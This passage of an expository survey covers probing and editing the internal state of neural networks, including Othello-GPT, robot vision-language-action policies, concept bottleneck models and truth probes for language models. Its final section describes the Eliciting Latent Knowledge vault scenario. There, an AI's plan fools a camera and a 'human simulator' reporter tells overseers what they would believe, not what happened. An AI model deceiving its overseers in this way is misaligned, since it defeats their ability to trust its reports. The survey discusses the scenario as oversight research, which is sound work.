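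The network, Othello-GPT, has eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square that starts empty. Li and colleagues trained one copy to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves, and another on about 112,000 championship games. Neither copy was given the rules, a picture of the board or which squares are neighbours. The first copy's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time and the second's 5.17%, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To test whether the network had memorised games, Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it, about a quarter of all possible games. A network trained on the rest still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

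The moves determine the board completely, so the correct belief is always certain. Othello-GPT has to track a hidden state, but unlike Livingstone, it doesn't have to weigh rival explanations.

### Probes for 64 squares

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each of the 64 squares as empty, black or white. They tried linear probes and nonlinear ones with a single hidden layer. The table gives the lowest error rate at any layer.

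| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, no training | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random legal games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the concern that the nonlinear probe computed the board itself, since flexible probes can do so. The top row of the table is evidence against this, because a network with random weights also passes on information about the moves, yet the nonlinear probe could work out little of the board from it. But training might only have rearranged the moves into a form from which a probe can more easily work out the board.

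### Black and white, or mine and yours

The linear probes did badly because their labels were black and white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the copy trained on random games and labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player whose turn it was, and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. With these labels, a linear probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly at the best layer, compared with 75.0% for a linear probe on the same network using black and white.

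The players alternate, so a pattern of activations that means "mine" is evidence for black on odd turns and for white on even turns. A linear probe gives each activation a fixed weight, so over a whole game this evidence cancels out. Colour is the XOR of whose turn it is and whether the disc is mine. A linear probe can't compute an XOR, but a probe with a hidden layer can, which is why the nonlinear probes succeeded. Averaged over a game, about half the squares are empty, so a probe that recognised empty squares and guessed the colour of the rest would be right about 75% of the time. The black-and-white linear probe performed roughly that well.

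An operator using only linear probes for black and white would have wrongly concluded that the network did not represent which player held each square. Nanda and colleagues warn of "projecting our preconceptions". Their labels make sense in hindsight, since the rules are the same for both players, but people watching a game see black and white discs. Livingstone's operators did not face this problem because they read terms that engineers had chosen.

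In other cases it may be unclear which label is natural. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that calculates gravity and has a neuron encoding the square of the distance between two objects. Someone looking for distance would call this encoding nonlinear, but Newton's law uses the squared distance.

The network also linearly represents which discs the latest move flipped. Nanda and colleagues had not expected this. The information would be useful to a program that updates the board one move at a time, but a transformer does not work that way.

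### Changing one square

Both teams changed the network's internal board to find out whether the network uses it. Suppose three neighbouring squares in a line are empty, white and black, in that order, and it is black's turn. Black may play on the empty square because that traps the white disc. If the white disc were black, the move would be illegal unless it trapped a disc on another line. So if the network uses its board, changing its record of the middle disc from white to black should make it stop predicting the move.

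In one of Li and colleagues' cases, the aim was to turn square C4 black. They ran the network on the moves as usual, up to the fifth layer, and used the nonlinear probe to read the board from the activations at the latest move. Then they adjusted those activations in small steps:

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

Here x is the list of activations, and L measures how far the probe's reading is from the target board. The gradient ∂L/∂x gives the direction in which L grows fastest, so subtracting it reduces L, and α sets the size of the step. The weights of the network and the probe stay the same.

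After this edit, the probe read C4 as black. But after the next layer, it read C4 as its original colour again, because that layer also drew on unedited activations from earlier moves. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the edit after each remaining layer, and the original colour stopped returning. The network's most likely moves then exactly matched the legal moves on the altered board.

They did this for 1,000 positions. If the altered board had N legal moves, they took the network's top N predictions and counted the illegal moves included and the legal ones left out. The edit reduced the average number of these errors from 2.68 to 0.12. In a second set of 1,000 cases, the altered board was one that no legal game can produce, and the edit reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. No game in the training data led to such a board, so the network could not have memorized these predictions.

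With the right labels, the edit is much simpler. Nanda and colleagues added a fixed direction d, taken from their linear probe, to the activations at every layer:

x′ = x + αd

d is the direction for "mine" when the edit turns an opponent's disc into the player's own, and the direction for "empty" when the edit removes a disc.

| Change to the board | Errors without an edit | Nonlinear edit | Adding a direction |
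|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Changing the belief read by the most accurate Mess3 probe barely affected the predictions, so that probe failed this kind of test. In Othello-GPT, the network does use the probe's directions. This also removes most of the doubt about whether the probe computes the board itself, because a board that existed only in the probe would give no control over the network's moves.

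### How this compares with a ground update

An edit to Othello-GPT and the health update designed for Livingstone both give one state variable a new value and change what the system does next. Ground staff only had to name the device and its status, but Nanda and colleagues first had to find the variable, which took the right labels and around 100,000 training examples with known boards.

The edit is also less durable than a health update, which lasted until new readings contradicted it. Li and colleagues edited activations only at the latest move and checked only the next prediction. After another move, the network would recompute the board from the move list, which would still describe the original game, so the change would probably fade. An operator would have to keep reapplying the edit, as they did from layer to layer.

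Correcting a mode in Livingstone also updated the variables that depended on it. Othello-GPT holds all 64 squares in one list of activations, so an edit meant for one square can disturb others. Li and colleagues tried to prevent this by penalizing changes to the other 63 squares, but the penalty did not clearly help. Average errors ranged from 0.19 to 0.77 depending on its strength, compared with 0.22 without it. The network also gave no sign of rejecting the impossible boards, so an operator who entered an inconsistent state by mistake would get confident predictions based on it.

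Reading the board again may not show whether a correction has worked. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained networks on mixtures of ordinary Othello and variants of it. In one variant, only the discs at the two ends of a trapped line change colour. The same moves can be legal in both games but produce different boards, so here there are two possible explanations for the moves. From the fifth layer on, a probe could read the probability that the game was ordinary Othello, with an average error of about 0.1. When Chawla and colleagues pushed the fifth-layer activations towards the variant, the network predicted more of the variant's moves. But the variant's board, as read by a probe, hardly changed, even on squares where the two games differed. They conclude that the network keeps both boards and adjusts the weight given to each, much as an operator might treat two candidates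 in an ambiguity group.

The network drops a candidate board if it is unlikely enough. In a second variant, trapped discs disappear and players may move next to any of their own discs. Of 20 million random games of this variant, only about 19 would still look like ordinary Othello after ten moves. On longer sequences that fitted both games, a probe read the ordinary board with about 99% accuracy and the variant's board with only 67%. Pushing the second layer towards the variant raised accuracy on the variant's board to 77%, which recovered the dropped board only in part, while the original Livingstone could not recover a dropped state.

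### Good predictions from a patchy model

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, argue that neither predicting legal moves nor having accurate probes proves that a network has a coherent model of its world. They describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 high, until all are full. Any column that isn't full is a legal choice. A program that ignores the game and picks columns at random would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

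They propose two tests that look further ahead. The compression test takes two histories that lead to the same state and checks whether the network allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes two histories that lead to different states and checks whether the network identifies continuations that are legal after only one of them. The original Livingstone would pass the compression test by design, because it predicted the next state from stored modes, regardless of how the spacecraft had reached them.

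One of their networks learned from directions for the shortest taxi routes in Manhattan. Almost all its turns were legal, and a linear probe identified the current intersection 91% of the time, but the network scored 0.10 out of 1 on the compression test. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 1% of its turns with random legal ones, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. They also drew the map implied by the routes of another network, trained on random walks through the city, and it contained streets that ran in physically impossible directions.

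They then tested both copies of Othello-GPT. The last column of the table shows how many games a network completed without an illegal move when they replaced 10% of its moves with random legal ones.

| Training games | Compression | Share of true distinctions found | Valid games after detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Championship | 0.00 | 0.27 | 5% |
| Random legal moves | 0.98 | 1.00 | 97% |

So the copy that Nanda and colleagues edited passes, and the championship copy fails badly. Random play leads to a wide range of positions, most of which experts avoid. The championship copy also had far fewer games to learn from, but random routes gave the more robust network in the Manhattan case too. An operator's records are more like championship games, since they mostly show a system that people are running well. A network trained on them may have a poor model of the unusual states that matter most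 in diagnosis.

Even the copy trained on random games might not use its board for other tasks. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* gave each Othello board a random label of 0 or 1, trained networks on a few examples, and checked whether they gave the same answer for two games that ended in the same position. A transformer already trained on random Othello games scored 0.70, where 1 is perfect, and one without that training scored 0.71. Othello training did help some other designs, raising a recurrent network's score from 0.23 to 0.63. As with positions on a line, networks tended to treat boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. When the researchers trained a network to output the whole board, it often got squares wrong, but its board frequently allowed the same legal moves as the true one.

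The same work includes a starker example from physics. A transformer trained on simulated orbits predicted planets' positions almost perfectly. It was then trained to predict gravitational force, and a search for a formula that fitted its answers produced a different, nonsensical law for each of five samples of solar systems.

In chess, the board that a probe reads from a network seems less closely tied to the network's moves. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 chess networks and set them against opponents that played only legal moves. One opponent always chose the move most likely to provoke an illegal reply. Against a network trained on ten million random games, it provoked one in 97% of games, while an opponent that moved at random did so in 67%. A third opponent chose moves that made a board probe as wrong as possible,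 and it provoked an illegal reply in only 54%. If the network had relied on the board that the probe read, making that board wrong should have led to more illegal replies than random play did.

Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of their networks the probed board had no causal role in the predictions, but their probes read the last layer. Li and colleagues had found that edits confined to Othello-GPT's deepest layers leave too little subsequent computation to change the predictions. The chess networks may use a board representation in their middle layers that these probes missed.

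### The defenders' replies

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, reply that the question is about what happens inside a network, not how well it performs. A lookup table could predict every position in noughts and crosses without containing a model of the game. They say a network has a world model if a simple function, such as a linear probe, can recover the state from its activations. To exclude trivial cases, the state must be harder to recover from the input or the output. They call the model causal if it also determines some aspect of what the network does. Othello-GPT's board meets this standard to a good approximation.

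The finding also holds beyond the original network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tested seven language models on Othello and found that the models learned very similar features of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) cites work that found a linear board even in transformers with one layer and one attention head. These results show that such boards are common, but they don't address the charge of incoherence.

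Li, Viégas and Wattenberg partly accept that criticism, agreeing that Othello-GPT also relies on brittle rules of thumb, so its board explains only some of its behaviour. For example, one neuron responds when a player has just taken A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. It pushes the network's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards the player who moved, regardless of who held the discs before. This is sometimes wrong, and later layers have to correct it. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the thirtieth move, the network sometimes identifies the legal moves before the layer where its board becomes fully correct. This happens more often towards the end of a game, when a rough rule about empty squares and their neighbours may be enough.

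If the network uses such shortcuts, an operator who corrects its board might not change its predictions. Nanda and colleagues checked this by repeating their edits on 1,000 positions after the thirtieth move. Average errors fell from 1.99 to 0.11, almost as low as in their main test, so the board still controlled most predictions there. But an average can hide rare failures. When Chawla and colleagues disabled the part of their network that distinguishes ordinary Othello from the first variant, the probability the network gave to legal moves fell only from 99.9% to 96.4%, but the probability it gave to moves that were legal only in the wrong game rose about a hundredfold, from 0.01% to 1.15%.

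## Robot policies: object states read by probes or built in by design

Livingstone's way of describing hardware also suits a robot's surroundings, where a drawer is open or closed and a bowl is on the table, in the gripper or on a plate. Many recent robots run on vision-language-action models (VLAs), neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and produce motor commands. The numbers inside these networks have no labels such as "drawer" or "bowl".

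*Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) describes two common designs for robot policies, which turn a robot's observations into actions. Both are built around a language model that also accepts images. In OpenVLA, the language model produces the movement as a series of tokens, which software converts into commands. In π0.5, a second network called the action expert uses the language model's activations to generate a smooth stretch of movement. The robot moves, takes a new picture and repeats the process. Developers mostly train these policies to imitate recorded demonstrations, so training rewards the right movement and doesn't require a description of the scene.

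### Object states in OpenVLA

In *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for such a description in OpenVLA's activations. In each of ten simulated tasks, a robot arm had to pick up one of two black bowls and put it on a plate. They listed 224 true-or-false statements about objects, such as "bowl 1 is on plate 1", and 12 about the action, such as "bowl 1 is grasped" and "the arm should move towards the plate". They trained two linear probes, one for each list, at each of OpenVLA's 33 layers.

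The probes were more than 90% accurate at most layers and did markedly worse only at the first. Lu and colleagues had expected to find facts about objects in early layers and facts about actions in later ones, but found no such pattern. They suspect the test was too easy, because everything except the two bowls started in the same place in every task and the destination was always the plate.

The accuracy figure is also hard to interpret. Statements that were true in fewer than 1% or more than 99% of frames were dropped, but the rest weren't balanced, so a probe that always output "false" would have scored 95% on a statement that was true in 5% of frames. The test runs were separate from the training runs but came from the same ten tasks, so the probes were never tested on a new scene. All the runs succeeded, whereas an operator most needs a reading when something goes wrong.

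Lu and colleagues built a live display much like Stanley on Deep Space 1. It showed the camera image, updated about five times a second, next to the list of statements. A statement turned green when it became true and red when it became false, and after the run the user could go back through earlier moments with a slider. Unlike Deep Space 1's staff, the user could compare each reading with a picture. As on Stanley, the colours did not show uncertainty.

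The readings also went to DIARC, a program that reasons with symbolic facts, which could use them to detect contradictions such as a bowl being both on a plate and in a drawer. But correcting a fact in DIARC would not change anything in OpenVLA, and Lu and colleagues did not try to edit OpenVLA's activations.

An operator may also want to know what will happen next. *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* (Molinari, Nevali and colleagues, 2025) found that probes predicted the change from one state to the next better from OpenVLA's activations than from baseline embeddings. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a probe whose weights depend on the planned action, much as the prediction step of the Bayes update depends on the command just sent. On a later version of OpenVLA, this probe was competitive with much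 more flexible nonlinear ones.

### Moving a drawer while the robot stays still

When a robot opens a drawer, the drawer and the arm move together. A probe can therefore give the right answer by reading the position of the arm. Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Natural State-Prediction Accuracy can Hide Weak Controlled Responsiveness in VLA Readouts*, tested for this by separating the two in a simulator. They trained probes on ordinary runs, then held the arm in place and set the drawer to six different positions. They did the same with a faucet. Their measure of response is

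g = (change in the reading) / (true change in position)

between the two ends of the range. A perfect probe gives 1, and a probe that doesn't react to the object gives 0.

| Object and model | Average error in ordinary runs | Average g with the arm held still |
|---|---|---|
| Drawer, SmolVLA | 5.6 mm | 0.18 |
| Drawer, OpenVLA | 3.9 mm | 0.15 |
| Faucet, SmolVLA | 4.4° | 0.02 |
| Faucet, OpenVLA | 3.3° | 0.05 |

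When the drawer moved by 16 cm, the reading from SmolVLA changed by only about 3 cm. Kim and colleagues found that elapsed time and the robot's configuration were enough to predict the drawer's position accurately in ordinary runs. An operator could therefore find the reading reliable for weeks, but if the drawer then jammed while the arm kept moving, the reading would probably still show it opening.

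The held-arm images may have combined arm and object positions that never occurred together in the probes' training data, which could explain part of the weak response. General-purpose image models showed the same pattern, so it isn't specific to robot policies. The pattern didn't appear for a mug that could stand anywhere, because the probe's estimate of that mug's position was already off by 13 cm in ordinary runs.

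When Kim and colleagues replaced 36 ordinary training images with 36 matched held-arm images, errors fell on held-arm images but rose in ordinary runs. Training on a mixture reduced both kinds of error in some settings.

These tests do not show that the policy relied on the information the probes read. In a task with a stove, the probe readings barely responded to changes in the object, yet the policy usually succeeded.

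### When the reading and the movement disagree

Other experiments compared a probe's reading with what the robot did. *ProbeAct* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) used a probe to estimate where objects were from the activations of OpenVLA-OFT, the later version of OpenVLA. In 300 simulated runs with rearranged objects, it measured how far the probe's estimate and the place where the gripper first closed were from the target object.

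| Runs | Error of the probe | Error of the gripper |
|---|---|---|
| Successful | 3.4 cm | 7.8 cm |
| Failed | 10.4 cm | 34.9 cm |

In failed runs, the activations still held a rough location for the object while the arm went somewhere else. (Zhang and colleagues' text gives 12.4 cm for the probe in these runs, but the table's 10.4 cm fits the overall average better.) They conclude that the policy locates the object correctly and then repeats a memorised movement. This is plausible, but their probe was a nonlinear network with several layers and may have done some of the locating itself.

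They then had a separate program act on the readings. If the gripper rose and the probe's estimate of the object's height did not, the program treated the grasp as failed and pushed the arm back for another attempt. After a second failure in the same place, it kept the arm out of that area. The success rate on a set of altered scenes rose from 69.6% to 74.1%. Some of the gain may have come from other signals, since the program also checked whether the gripper had closed completely without holding anything. The arrangement resembles Remote Agent, in which one program estimated the state and others acted on it.

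Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, recorded activations from the action expert of the policy π0.5 while a real robot arm put a plush toy in a bowl, then replayed them after instructing the arm to stack blocks. The arm went for the toy in 18 of 26 trials. When the tasks were swapped, the replayed block-stacking activations overrode the instruction in all 26 trials. Random activations of the same size did so in 1 of 48.

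So these activations control the arm. To find out what they represent, the researchers moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its position during the recording and replayed the activations. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the old position and closed there, even if nothing was there. Without the replay, it went to the object's new position. The replayed activations therefore specified a place, so "reach for the toy" would be the wrong label for them.

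Grant and colleagues also found that probes could easily read some information that had little effect on the robot's behavior. In every language-based policy they studied, a linear probe could identify the type of instruction the robot had received, such as a correct one or an empty one, with over 99% accuracy. But when they told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 runs.

In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) ran three increasingly strict tests of whether a probe could read the fraction of the task remaining from π0.5. A linear probe explained 95% of the variation in this fraction in ordinary runs. They then changed the instruction, for example from the pear to the apple, while the robot continued with the pear. The probe's output hardly changed, so it depended on the images rather than the task. After they retrained the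 probe at a deeper layer with examples of swapped instructions, it responded to the swap but explained only 33% of the variation in ordinary runs.

In their strictest test, Bhardwaj and colleagues edited the first layer so that the original probe would read the task as further along. The reading returned to its old value from the next layer on, and the robot did not switch to actions from a later stage. Li and colleagues saw edited squares revert in the same way in Othello-GPT, and the edit held only when they repeated it after every layer. Because Bhardwaj and colleagues edited only one layer, their test is weak evidence that the policy does not use information about its progress. The reading still worked as an alarm in unfamiliar scenes. If it showed much more work left than usual at that point in a run, the robot had probably stalled. One probe worked on several tasks, including some it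 had not been trained on.

### Edits that change a robot's choice

Some edits do change what a robot does. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, steered a physical arm by overwriting activations. Buurmeijer and colleagues instead use a linear probe to decide how large a change to make. If the probe's reading r is outside the desired range, they add

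u = (r* − r) w / ‖w‖²

to the activations, where r* is the nearest acceptable value and w is the list of the probe's weights. This is the smallest change that brings the reading to r*, and if the reading is already acceptable they add nothing. They tested the method with π0.5 on a real robot, with 50 runs per entry in the table.

| Desired choice | Unmodified | Reworded instruction | Häon and colleagues' method | Probe-based edit |
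|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug by the handle, not the rim | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Banana for the blender, not a metal fork | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Glass bowl for the oven, not plastic | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

This is good evidence that the policy uses the directions the probes found. However, the researchers fitted the probes on the 50 unmodified runs of the same tasks, so the results provide little evidence about new scenes. The edits also changed what the robot was about to do, whereas a health update for Livingstone changed what the software treated as true. An equivalent test would edit the policy's internal state to represent a drawer as open when the camera image suggests it is closed, then check whether the arm moves as if the drawer were open.

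Buurmeijer and colleagues probed four models for the robot's own state. The probes explained 81% to 100% of the variation in the hand's position on a held-out tenth of the data. But all the models except OpenVLA could receive measurements of the robot's position as input, so some of these probes may only have recovered those measurements.

### Concept bottlenecks

Instead of searching a finished network for a readable state, engineers can require one during training. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, do this by splitting a network into two parts:

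ŷ = f(g(x))

The first part, g, turns the input x into a short list of named concepts. The second part, f, computes the answer ŷ from that list alone. In one example, x is a knee X-ray, the ten concepts include bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and ŷ is the severity of arthritis. People have to label the concepts only in the training data.

A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image can correct that entry, and f then recomputes the severity. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections and report that accuracy rose substantially above that of a standard network. When a concept is stored as an unbounded number, the person needs a rule for what to enter. According to *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), the usual rule is to enter the 95th percentile of the concept's values in the data for "present" and the 5th percentile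 for "absent".

Changing a concept can affect the answer only if the network uses that concept to compute the answer. Koh and colleagues also trained a network that predicted the concepts and the answer side by side. It was slightly more accurate than the standard network, but changing its concepts could not affect its answer. Lu and colleagues' display has the same limitation.

Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train the two parts, using the X-rays and photographs of 200 bird species described by 112 concepts such as wing colour. In independent training, f learns from the true concepts. In sequential training, g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions. In joint training, both parts learn together, and the concepts can shift somewhat to improve the answer.

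| Training | Error in arthritis grade | Wrong bird species | Wrong bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Standard network, concepts read by a probe | 0.441 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

The bottleneck did not increase error on the X-rays, but it added 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points on the birds. Its concept predictions were wrong about a third as often as a probe's readings of a standard network.

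### Robots that act on named concepts

The same structure works for a policy. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) writes it as

π(a | o) = π_act(a | f(o))

where o is the observation, f(o) is the list of concept estimates and a is the action. If two robots collide, an engineer can look at both lists and may be able to tell which robot had misjudged the other's location.

In *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023) used reinforcement learning to train such policies for a game of tag. Attacking robots tried to reach a goal, and defenders tried to tag them first. The defenders' concepts included the position of each opponent, which opponent to pursue, whether it was within range, and the attackers' strategy.

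Most of these concepts follow directly from the observation, which contained the position and speed of every robot. The attackers' strategy was hidden, and could be to sweep in from the left, sweep in from the right or move at random. The network assigned a probability to each strategy. A person could read these probabilities as an explicit belief state with three entries, like the one for the heater.

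An expert can overwrite a predicted concept while the policy runs. Zabounidis and colleagues found this especially useful when they moved policies from the simulator to four small wheeled robots, whose speeds and accelerations differed from the simulated ones. The concept predictions became less reliable, and corrections reduced the resulting errors. However, the network predicts its concepts from each new observation, so a single correction would last only one step, and the expert would have to repeat it or hold the value fixed.

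A bottleneck can control a policy without being readable. *Prism* (2026) describes Go-playing agents that assign each position to one of a set of numbered concepts and choose their move accordingly. The bottleneck did not measurably reduce performance. The agent beat a standard Go program in every game, but won only 51.8% of games when the researchers replaced its moves under concept C16 with random legal ones. C16 clearly matters, since it was active in just 15.4% of positions, but a person cannot tell from its number what it represents.

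### Keeping an estimate apart from its uncertainty

Recurrent agents like those of Lambrechts and colleagues store everything they remember in one unlabelled list of numbers. Xiao (2026), in *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, proposes dividing the memory into the agent's estimate, μ, and its uncertainty, Σ, written together as b = (μ, Σ). RWKV is a type of recurrent network that trains in parallel, as a transformer does. The agent updates two running summaries of its observations, computes μ from one and Σ from both, and uses μ and Σ to choose its action.

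Xiao tested a simplified version in a guessing game. A hidden label is either +1 or −1, and each observation is the label plus random noise. The amount of noise is also hidden and differs from game to game. At every step the agent can guess, which scores +1 if right and −1 if wrong, or wait for another observation, which scores −0.05.

An estimate alone isn't enough to play this well. By Bayes' rule, if the two labels start out equally likely, n observations with average m and noise of standard deviation σ give

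log( P(+1) / P(−1) ) = 2nm / σ²

Suppose two observations average 0.5. If σ is 0.5, the label is +1 with 99.97% probability, and the agent should guess. If σ is 1.2, the probability is 80%, and another observation may be worthwhile.

| Agent | Average score | Score with more noise than in training |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.909 | 0.630 |
| Undivided memory | 0.924 | 0.643 |
| Separate estimate and uncertainty | 0.919 | 0.650 |

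The differences between the two agents with memory are smaller than the spread across three training runs, so the experiment doesn't establish that the division helps.

In this game, a person could understand the variables because Xiao chose what to average. The estimate was a running average of the observations, so a value near +1 meant that the label was probably +1. In the full design, the network learns from reward how to compute μ and Σ. The entries of μ are meant to stand for particular facts, and Σ is meant to measure uncertainty about them, but nothing forces them to do so. A robot's operator would still need a probe to find out which entry of μ, if any, referred to the drawer.

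Xiao also tried training μ and Σ to match the exact belief, which would have given them a fixed meaning. When tested with more noise than in training, this agent scored 0.634, compared with 0.650 for the agent without the extra training, and its confidence matched its accuracy less well. The differences are again small, and the game is too simple to show whether a fixed meaning usually lowers performance.

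### Leakage through named concepts

Even a concept with a clear name and an accurate value may carry information that the name doesn't cover. Suppose a robot policy acts through a concept called "drawer open", with a value between 0 and 1. Training might produce a value of 0.97 when the drawer is open and the way is clear, and 0.93 when it is open and a cup stands in front of it. An operator would read both values as "open", and both would count as correct. The rest of the policy could still use the difference to steer the arm around the cup. If the operator rounded 0.93 up to 1, the arm might hit the cup.

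Researchers call this leakage. Livingstone's modes could not leak, because a valve's mode was a symbol such as "stuck closed", which could not hold any other information. Margeloiu (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, raised an early doubt about learned concepts, finding that they did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) explains that leakage occurs when f receives graded values instead of a plain yes or no, and that researchers have demonstrated it in both joint and sequential training.

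Leakage doesn't reduce a network's accuracy, so ordinary testing can miss it. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes training one simple classifier to predict the answer from the true concepts and another to predict it from the network's concepts. If the second is more accurate, the network's concepts must contain extra information about the answer.

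Another check is to give f the true value of every concept. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) points out that accuracy should not fall if f relies on what the concepts mean. A fall would show that f had depended on something else, and that an operator who corrects a concept's value could make the system less accurate.

A low leakage score also doesn't show that a network uses its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured how much more a predicted concept reveals about the answer than its true value does. A standard bottleneck scored 0.052, two later designs scored about 0.1, and a fourth, ECBM, scored only 0.002. But ECBM computes its answer from the image instead of its concepts, so leakage couldn't affect the answer. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) tests for this kind of bypass by setting concepts to wrong values. If the answers hardly get worse, the network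 isn't using its concepts much.

### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy for leakage is to round each concept to yes or no. This also discards uncertainty, so a drawer that is open with probability 55% looks the same as one that is certainly open. Independent training instead trains f only on true concepts, so f can't learn to exploit extra information in g's predictions. On Koh and colleagues' bird dataset, independent training had an error rate of 24.0%, compared with 19.9% for joint training. Part of joint training's advantage may therefore have come from leakage.

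Designers can also get more out of the labelled concepts by modelling how they depend on one another. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* takes this approach and reports no sign of leakage in its own design, but strong leakage in an older design that passes on continuous values. In an ordinary bottleneck, an operator who corrects one concept may have to correct several related ones by hand. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes models that use the dependencies to update the related concepts automatically, much as correcting a mode in Livingstone changed the variables that depended on it.

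The problem is often that the list of concepts is too short for the task. A complete list may be impractical, since Lu and colleagues needed 224 statements for one tabletop, and someone would have to label the nearly one million demonstrations OpenVLA learned from. Some designs therefore add a residual channel, a separate set of unlabelled numbers for whatever the concepts leave out. Zabounidis and colleagues gave some of their tag-playing policies such a channel, which let them drop two of the five kinds of concept (the opponents' positions and orientations). They also adjusted the channel during training so that it would not be correlated with the named concepts.

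The extra channel shows how much information the concepts miss, but not what that information means. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) notes that such residual information is hard to interpret. Zabounidis and colleagues expect corrections to work less well as the channel grows, because an expert can overwrite a named concept but has no way to fix an error in the residual.

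## Probes for what a language model takes to be true

Probes and concept bottlenecks for robots need separate labels for every fact. A language model can process any statement, so a single probe for whether the model takes a statement to be true might cover every fact people can put into words. An operator would need such a probe most when the model has worked out something the instruments don't show.

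### The vault problem

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A network called the predictor receives video from a camera in the vault and a plan, and predicts what the camera will show if the system carries out the plan. Software then searches for plans whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these plans keep the diamond safe, but others let a thief take it and make the camera show a diamond that is no longer there. To predict this false video, the predictor has to model how the plan interferes with the camera, so its activations should contain information about the interference that the video doesn't show.

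An obvious remedy is to train a second output, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" from the predictor's internal computation. People supply the answers in simple cases where they can tell what happened, and hope the reporter will also be right in harder ones.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would fit this training data equally well. A direct translator converts the predictor's internal state into human terms. If the predictor records what is at every point in space, for example, the translator searches those points for the diamond. A human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video and the plan. The two give different answers only when a person would be fooled, which doesn't happen in any of the training examples. If people sometimes label the examples wrongly, the human simulator fits the data better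 because it reproduces their mistakes.

Later proposals tried to make training prefer the direct translator. One was to reward reporters whose answers change with the predictor's internal state, because a human simulator ignores most of that state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* give a counterexample. A reporter could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among scenarios that a person would consider possible. Its answers would then depend on the state without reporting what the state represents.

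Livingstone's models gave sensors their own failure modes. An engineer who modelled the vault the same way would include the camera as a component, with a mode such as "showing a false picture". Staff could look up that entry, and it would not depend on what a person would conclude from the video. But a perfect picture is consistent with everything working, so Livingstone would probably never reach the tampered camera in its search unless the engineers had also written a rule for how the plan affects the camera. The predictor has learned something like that rule from data, but nobody has labelled the activations that hold the result.

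### Contrast-consistent search

A probe trained on human answers could learn to imitate human opinion. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a way to find a truth probe without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

CCS writes each yes-or-no question twice, for example as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The language model processes both versions, and software records the activations at the last token. The most obvious difference between the versions is the final word. To remove it, CCS subtracts the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" version, and does the same for "No". A linear probe then turns the activations into a number between 0 and 1 for each version, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No".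 Training adjusts the probe to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all questions:

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to one, so CCS penalises the squared difference between one and the sum of the two numbers. A probe could reduce this penalty to zero by outputting 0.5 for everything, so CCS adds the square of the smaller number, which penalises outputs near 0.5.

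| p⁺ | p⁻ | Inconsistency | Indecision | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
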